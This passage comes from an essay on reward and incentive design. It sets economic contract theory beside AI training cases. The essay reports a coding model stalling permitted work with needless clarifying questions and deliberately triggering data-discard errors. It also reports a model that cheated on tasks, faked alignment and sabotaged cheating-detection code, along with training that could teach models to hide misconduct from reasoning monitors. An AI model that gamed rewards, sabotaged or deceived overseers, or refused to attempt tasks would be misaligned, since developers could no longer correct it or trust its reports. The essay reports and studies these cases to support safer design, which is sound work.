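### When asking a question costs nothing

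Scoring can also make a model too cautious. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on the reactions of real users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from Composer's changes to a user's code. Composer learned to put off risky changes by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written.

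Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged the model from asking more of them. The model would have edited less and less if the engineers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Asking a question earned too much compared with attempting the task. Accuracy-only tests have the opposite problem, because not answering earns too little compared with guessing. A designer who learns from those tests only that errors need a penalty could easily create a reward that favors asking over attempting.

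Composer also exploited a rule for discarding training data. The engineers discarded attempts that contained a certain kind of technical error, so those attempts could not lower the model's reward. Composer began to make the error deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers responded by counting attempts with the error as failures.

In principle, an engineer could have foreseen both problems by listing every outcome that carried no penalty and asking who would gain from it. Jackson and colleagues do not report what they expected. Discarding faulty data is routine, and they may not have thought of it as part of the reward. They fixed both problems after finding them, so a better forecast would probably have changed their design.

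They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model learns from real users, who complain if they don't get what they need. This is plausible for code that visibly fails, but Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting a change, and some software faults take months to appear.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Closing a loophole may not undo what a model has already learned from exploiting it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model had not been through this kind of training before.

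The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had intended, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made it behave well in chats, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it acted more independently.

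The researchers then added a line to the instructions for the programming tasks saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules and generalises from this, whereas it does not learn this if the instructions allow cheating. Bowles made a related point about people, whose response to an incentive depends partly on what they infer from it about appropriate behaviour.

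This comparison is good evidence that the meaning of a rewarded act affects what else a model learns, because only the description differed. We can't use it to estimate how often such misconduct arises in normal training, because the researchers picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

The researchers set out to produce the cheating and study its effects, so this was not neglect. Their result makes it harder for other developers to claim that they could not have known. Developers have had warnings about the cheating itself for much longer. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described badly specified rewards as a way for training to fail. A developer in 2024 could still reasonably have treated cheating on a programming test as a problem confined to programming, but that was no longer a safe assumption after November 2025.

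### A reward for playfulness and a plague of goblins

A harmless habit spread in a similar way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. A safety researcher had noticed a few examples and asked colleagues to count them, but the numbers did not seem alarming.

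The habit grew stronger in later models, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

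OpenAI applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. The company thinks reused training data contributed to the wider increase. Developers sometimes train a model on answers that earlier models wrote, so answers containing a word that one reward favours can become examples for later training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but used the words even more than its predecessor, and OpenAI found many of them in GPT-5.5's training examples. This supports the explanation, though the company did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward.

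In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

A designer might expect a reward for playful language to produce some verbal habit, but would be unlikely to predict this one, and OpenAI says it favoured the creatures "unknowingly". Its staff saw an early sign in November, but the apparent harm was a few odd metaphors, so a long investigation might reasonably have seemed excessive. It would therefore be unfair to call this neglect. With a better forecast, the staff would probably have adjusted the reward and kept the personality.

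### Keeping rewards away from a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* to look for misconduct. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal it instead of stopping. OpenAI took this into account in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for safer training, published on 28 September 2026. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, and developers should check their training data and avoid rewarding hacks in the first place.

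Developers have sometimes broken this rule by accident. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen its recent models' reasoning during some of their training. It let outsiders examine its analysis before publication, which is rare for such accounts. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis.

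Redwood was more critical of Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had reported that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of its Mythos model's chains of thought to the reward function during training. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, smaller error had also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

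These accidents do not meet the second condition for neglect if the developers correctly predicted how a model might respond and meant to keep its reasoning away from the reward, but made a mistake in carrying out that plan. Repeating the mistake is harder to excuse, because one such error is a warning that there may be others. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after it noticed the smaller accident.

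## Designing rewards when not every response can be foreseen

The developers of GPT-4o and Composer corrected their rewards after something had visibly gone wrong. A designer can also prepare in advance for responses she has not thought of, and economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Each relies on something else the designer knows or controls, such as a good measure of the outcome, and fails without it.

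### A guarantee against unknown actions

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studied a designer who knows only some of the agent's options, including at least one that would benefit her. She cannot say how likely the agent is to have others, so she judges each contract by the worst result it could produce. Carroll proved that some contract paying the agent a fixed share of output does at least as well by this standard as any other contract.

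Suppose the designer knows of one action, which produces an expected output of Y and costs the agent c. With a share s, he can earn sY − c by taking it. He will choose something else only if he does at least as well, and no action costs him less than zero, so his expected pay is at least sY − c whatever he does. The designer receives (1 − s)/s times his pay. She can therefore count on at least

(1 − s)/s · (sY − c) = (1 − s)(Y − c/s)

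A higher share of output gives the agent more reason to produce but leaves less for the designer. The best share is √(c/Y), which guarantees the designer (√Y − √c)². If Y is 100 and c is 16, the best share is 0.4 and the guarantee is 36.

| Agent's share | Designer's guarantee | Designer's result if he takes the known action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 20 |

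A designer who was sure that the agent could only take this action or do nothing would pay a share of 0.16, which just covers the agent's cost. But because the agent would then gain nothing from the known action, he would prefer any effortless action that produced even a little output. With a share of 0.4, he gains 24 from the known action. The worst case for the designer is then an effortless action that produces 60, which also earns the agent 24 and leaves the designer 36.

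A bonus for reaching a target can be less safe. Suppose the known action always produces 100, and the designer pays 40 for any output of 80 or more. The agent earns as much from the known action as before. But he might discover an effortless method that produces 80 in 60 percent of attempts and nothing in the rest, which lowers the designer's guarantee to 0.6 × (80 − 40) = 24.

Carroll showed that this result holds even if the agent has at most one action that the designer doesn't know about, as with the manager who overlooked that her staff could cut calls short.

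However, the designer must be able to measure the output she values. If the help-desk manager pays for calls answered, the guarantee covers calls answered, not problems solved. Carroll's result therefore doesn't undermine Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives where important work is hard to measure. Carroll also assumes that the agent never has to pay the designer and that he gains little privately from harmful actions, so the model doesn't suit a job in which he could steal everything he produces.

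Carroll offers the proof as a possible reason why simple shares are so common in real contracts. He does not insist that contract writers calculate worst cases; they may settle for a contract that works reasonably well under several rough assumptions, much as Simon's decision-makers settle for a satisfactory outcome. Shares are also easy to explain and calculate, so their popularity is weak evidence that anyone chose them for robustness.

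### Keeping agents uncertain about what will count

Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts would not improve Carroll's guarantee, but later work confirmed that choosing a contract at random can. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) examined using randomness for a different purpose, to stop agents from concentrating on whatever is easiest.

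In a model by Ederer and colleagues, the designer can measure two tasks and wants the agent to do some of each. The agent finds one task easier, but only he knows which. If she pays the same rate for both, he does only the easier one. Offering a choice of two contracts, each paying more for a different task, does not solve this. She needs each agent to pick the contract that pays more for the task he finds harder, but a contract that pays extra for a task appeals most to agents who find that task easy. They prove that no such menu with known rates gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

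The designer can announce that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks earns the higher rate, and reveal the result after the work is done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker can complete 12 easy units or 10 hard ones in a day, and that the chosen task pays 1 euro a unit and the other pays nothing. If he spends the whole day on the easy task, he earns 12 euros or nothing, an average of 6. If he divides the day equally, he earns 6 or 5 euros, an average of 5.50. A worker who dislikes risk may well divide the day.

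He will also want higher pay for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues found that known rates are better if the designer knows which task he prefers, if he hardly minds risk, or if she has little need for him to balance his effort between the tasks. The coin toss is better if, for example, he only slightly prefers one task, or if he is very averse to risk and the measures are accurate.

Real cases give some support for hiding the weights used to score performance. Students cover the whole syllabus when they can't see the exam in advance, and Bevan and Hood wanted more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for the same reason. American law schools cut full-time places and created jobs for their own graduates to climb the U.S. News ranking, which had published weights. U.S. News said it would become less open about its method. These cases show that agents exploit weights they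 know, but not that hospitals or law schools improved when the weights were hidden.

The designer also has to think of both tasks to include them in the draw, so the method would not have helped a manager who forgot about repeat calls. The method doesn't carry over easily to AI either, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and the trained system therefore behaves like a worker who doesn't mind risk. If a developer draws one of two reward functions for each attempt and hides the result, the best policy is the same as under the average of the two. For the draw to change the system's behaviour, she would need a training method that also penalises variation in reward.

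### Rules for people who plan one move ahead

A designer may know every action that her rule allows and still not know how far ahead people will think. In some allocation systems, participants do best by reporting what they truly want, yet they misreport it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) cites studies of applicants who ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. It concludes that participants often have to see for themselves that honesty is their best strategy.

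In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) classify rules by how many of their own future moves people must plan. An action passes their test if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any alternative. To work out the worst outcome, a person may rely on the moves she has planned but must allow for anything after them.

Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100 and the price in a rising auction has reached 60. If she can't plan her next move, staying in looks risky because she might end up paying 140, but dropping out might also be a mistake because she might have won at 60. If she can plan one move ahead, she sees that she can stay in now and drop out at her next turn, which can't be worse for her than dropping out now. If she were instead offered the painting at a fixed price of 60, she wouldn't need to plan. A winning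 strategy in chess, if one exists, may require a player to plan dozens of moves ahead.

Under such a rule, people's best action now is the same whatever they believe about the distant future, so the designer doesn't need to know those beliefs. Priority policies are similar in that they can attract voters who mispredict what others will do.

Simple rules can limit what a designer achieves. Pycia and Troyan show that offering a painting to one buyer after another at a fixed price can't ensure that it goes to whoever values it most, whereas an auction with a rising price can. In other settings, the designer loses little by keeping the rules simple. If people take turns choosing from the remaining places at a school, nobody has to plan ahead and the result is still efficient, meaning that no exchange could help one person without hurting another.

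The theory fits eBay's shift from auctions to fixed prices in the 2000s, though buyers may just have disliked waiting for auctions to end. Its main limitation is that it protects people from confusion only about the moves that the designer has written into the rules. The help-desk staff, for example, cut their calls short because they perfectly understood their very simple bonus of one euro per call.

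### Treating a written reward as evidence

AI developers face a related problem when they write a reward function with some situations in mind and the system later encounters others. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas a standard algorithm takes it literally. Their algorithm infers which true goals would have led her to write that reward for the situations she was considering.

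The method assumes that a designer with true goal *w* is more likely to write a reward function *v* if it leads to behaviour that serves *w* well:

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · value of v's behaviour according to w)

Here β measures how reliable the designer is, and the value refers only to the environment she designed for. Combining this formula with a prior belief about her goals gives a probability for each possible goal.

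In the researchers' example, a robot crosses terrain made of grass and dirt paths. The designer's maps contain no lava, so she sets no penalty for it. On a new map, a robot that takes the reward literally will walk through lava if that is the shortest route. Inverse reward design does not treat the missing penalty as evidence of how she feels about lava, because a penalty would not have changed the robot's behavior on her maps. A cautious planner therefore allows for the possibility that lava is terrible and goes around it. In small simulated worlds, robots that planned this way largely avoided the lava.

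But inverse reward design assumes that the reward worked in the situations the designer had in mind, so it can't correct her mistakes about those situations. Many practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study wrote reward functions that failed in one of the task's own layouts. If such a reward makes an agent stand at the water all day, a robot using inverse reward design will infer that the designer wanted this. Caution also helps only if the robot can recognise something new and has a safe alternative. A car that treats every unfamiliar object as a possible disaster may not drive at all.

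Developers have since applied similar caution to RLHF by training several reward models and lowering an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that this reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often made the same errors.

In 2021 He and Dragan published *assisted reward design*, a method that searches for environments in which the designer's current reward might lead to the wrong behaviour, and shows them to her while she is still developing the system. She revises the reward and the search starts again. In a simplified driving task, the car's behaviour in new environments improved more quickly with these suggestions. The method complements the alignment coefficient, which can check a reward only against trajectories already supplied. But it can search only environments the simulator can produce, so a simulator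 without cyclists cannot show her how the car treats them. The designer also has to recognise a failure when she sees one.

### Drawing what a system could gain from

A designer can also look for unwanted incentives before training a system by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows lead from each decision or event to whatever it affects. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues gave a test for these diagrams: a system can have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

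A system that chooses which posts to show and earns reward for clicks may gain by changing readers' opinions, since posts can change those opinions and the opinions affect what readers click on. Developers could instead reward the clicks they would predict from the opinions readers held before seeing the posts. The choice of posts would still affect the reward, but the change in readers' opinions would not. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation removes a similar indirect effect on the reward when it hides the conversation from the model that predicts the outcome.

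In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives that a given diagram implies. It does not show how strong those incentives are or whether training will lead a system to act on them. Even with the path removed, the reader's opinions can still change as a side effect, though the system earns nothing by changing them.

The result depends on which arrows the designer draws. A manager who forgets that dissatisfied customers ring back will leave out the arrow from short calls to later calls, so her diagram won't show the problem she most needs to see. Drawing the diagram may prompt her to ask what else a short call affects, but nobody seems to have tested whether designers who draw such diagrams predict responses better than those who don't.

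### Training without credit for later steps

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so a system can learn to prepare an exploit long before it brings any reward. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

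In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. The following numbers are invented:

| Tests the model writes | Overseer's rating of the tests | Chance that the program passes them |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trivial | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If a model writes both the tests and the program, and is rewarded only when the program passes, training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the model's choice of tests earns only the overseer's rating, so training favours thorough ones. Passing the tests later affects only the reward for writing the program.

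The researchers also used a loan-review task, in which a model could hide information about an applicant in a summary for use in a later decision, and a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera. In all three settings, ordinary training produced a multi-step exploit, while MONA avoided it. The researchers had built the settings around exploits they already knew, which makes the comparison clear but gives little evidence of how often the method would help in commercial training.

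MONA still depends on the foresight of an overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one. If the overseer can't see why an unusual first step is useful, the system will not learn to take it, so it may miss good strategies that ordinary training would find. The overseer may also approve a step that later causes harm. But training gives the system no reason to seek out harm that the overseer has failed to foresee. That protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on how earlier actions turned out, because the system is then rewarded for steering those outcomes.

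MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step, such as a chatbot getting an immediate high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. Hindsight simulation addresses this problem by giving the rater more information about consequences, whereas MONA deliberately keeps later consequences out of the reward. Which method is better depends on whether the greater danger is a rater who can't predict outcomes or a system that can manipulate them.

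### What a trial can reveal

A designer who can't predict how people will respond to a reward may be able to observe it in a small trial. The help-desk manager could have offered the bonus to two of her ten workers for a month. She wouldn't have needed to foresee that they would shorten their calls, but she would have needed to measure something that revealed it. Counting only answered calls would have made the bonus look like a success. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

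Even a count of solved problems could mislead her. If the phone system assigns callers at random, about eight in ten of those who call back will reach a worker without the bonus. These extra calls would make the comparison group busier, so the bonus would look better than it is. She could avoid this by offering the bonus to a whole help desk and comparing that desk with another that serves different customers.

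Trials also need to run long enough for harms to appear. A one-week trial of the fine in Haifa would not have shown the rise in late pickups. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of customers or of interest in the work, take much longer to appear, and adding participants to a short trial won't reveal them.

Other harms are too rare to show up reliably in a small trial. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of containing no examples. At the same rate, if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had held one conversation a week, about 50,000 conversations a week would have contained dangerous advice. In a *staged release*, a developer offers a system to gradually larger groups, so rare problems can appear before everyone is exposed to them. This works only if someone is looking for the problems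 and is willing to stop the release.

Some responses occur only when a rule covers many people. Help with job applications may let a few people find work faster by taking jobs that others would have got. In a French experiment published in 2013, Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young job seekers who were offered such help across 235 local areas, and found that the gains came partly at the expense of those who did not get it. In a trial that helped only a few job seekers in each area and compared them with their neighbours, the neighbours' losses would have been counted as part of the benefit.

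A small trial also gives people little reason to invest in evasion. Few drivers would buy a second car to get around a one-month driving ban, but many did when Mexico City's ban seemed permanent. People may also change their behaviour to influence what the designer does next. Some refrigerant plants increased production in the years that determined their later limits on carbon credits.

### Revising a rule without creating a new incentive

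Some responses appear only after a full launch, so a designer can decide in advance when she will review a rule and what would make her change it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, proposed that developers of reinforcement learning systems record such plans in a *reward report*. The report records which kinds of feedback and measures the developers considered, why they chose their reward, and the conditions for updating the report once they have evaluated the system in use. Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use these reports to check what a system optimises for.

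In a useful entry, the help desk manager would predict that the number of solved problems will not fall, and commit to ending the bonus if repeat calls rise by more than 5 percent in a month. She would then have to measure repeat calls, and she would have a dated record of what she expected, which most of the field cases lack. Gilbert and colleagues proposed these reports but did not test whether they lead to better rewards. An entry can include only problems that somebody has thought of, so the review should also look at complaints and odd cases that no measure covers.

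Revising a reward scheme can create a new incentive. If a firm raises workers' targets whenever they work fast, the workers have a reason to slow down, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Soviet managers who avoided beating their targets by much did so for this reason. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) tested whether warehouse workers would respond the same way. Their employer randomly assigned some of 1,294 new employees to a bonus scheme in which their current speed affected their future targets, giving them a reason to hold back.

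The researchers estimated that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent. The actual workers slowed down by 0.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, 1,447 workers had ten months and more chances to learn, and they slowed down by 1.0 percent. The workers did care about money, since their output had risen by 12.5 percent when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to their hourly wage.

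The warehouse workers seem to have overlooked the ratchet because the scheme was complicated. In an online experiment with workers from the same warehouse, 19 percent mentioned the incentive to slow down when they described the best strategy under a complex scheme. Under a simpler version, 44 percent did, and workers came close to the response the researchers had calculated was best for them. In the version of the study published in 2025, Abeler and colleagues also conclude that the workers' overlooking the ratchet improved efficiency.

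The firm thus benefited from its workers' limited foresight, but a designer can't rely on this. A colleague or a trade union could explain the scheme to the workers, and an AI system trained on the same reward might find the flaw by trial and error. She can weaken the ratchet by promising to revise targets only on fixed dates and in response to side effects, not because people have performed well. But if she mistakenly set a target far too low, she must either keep paying for easy work or break her promise.
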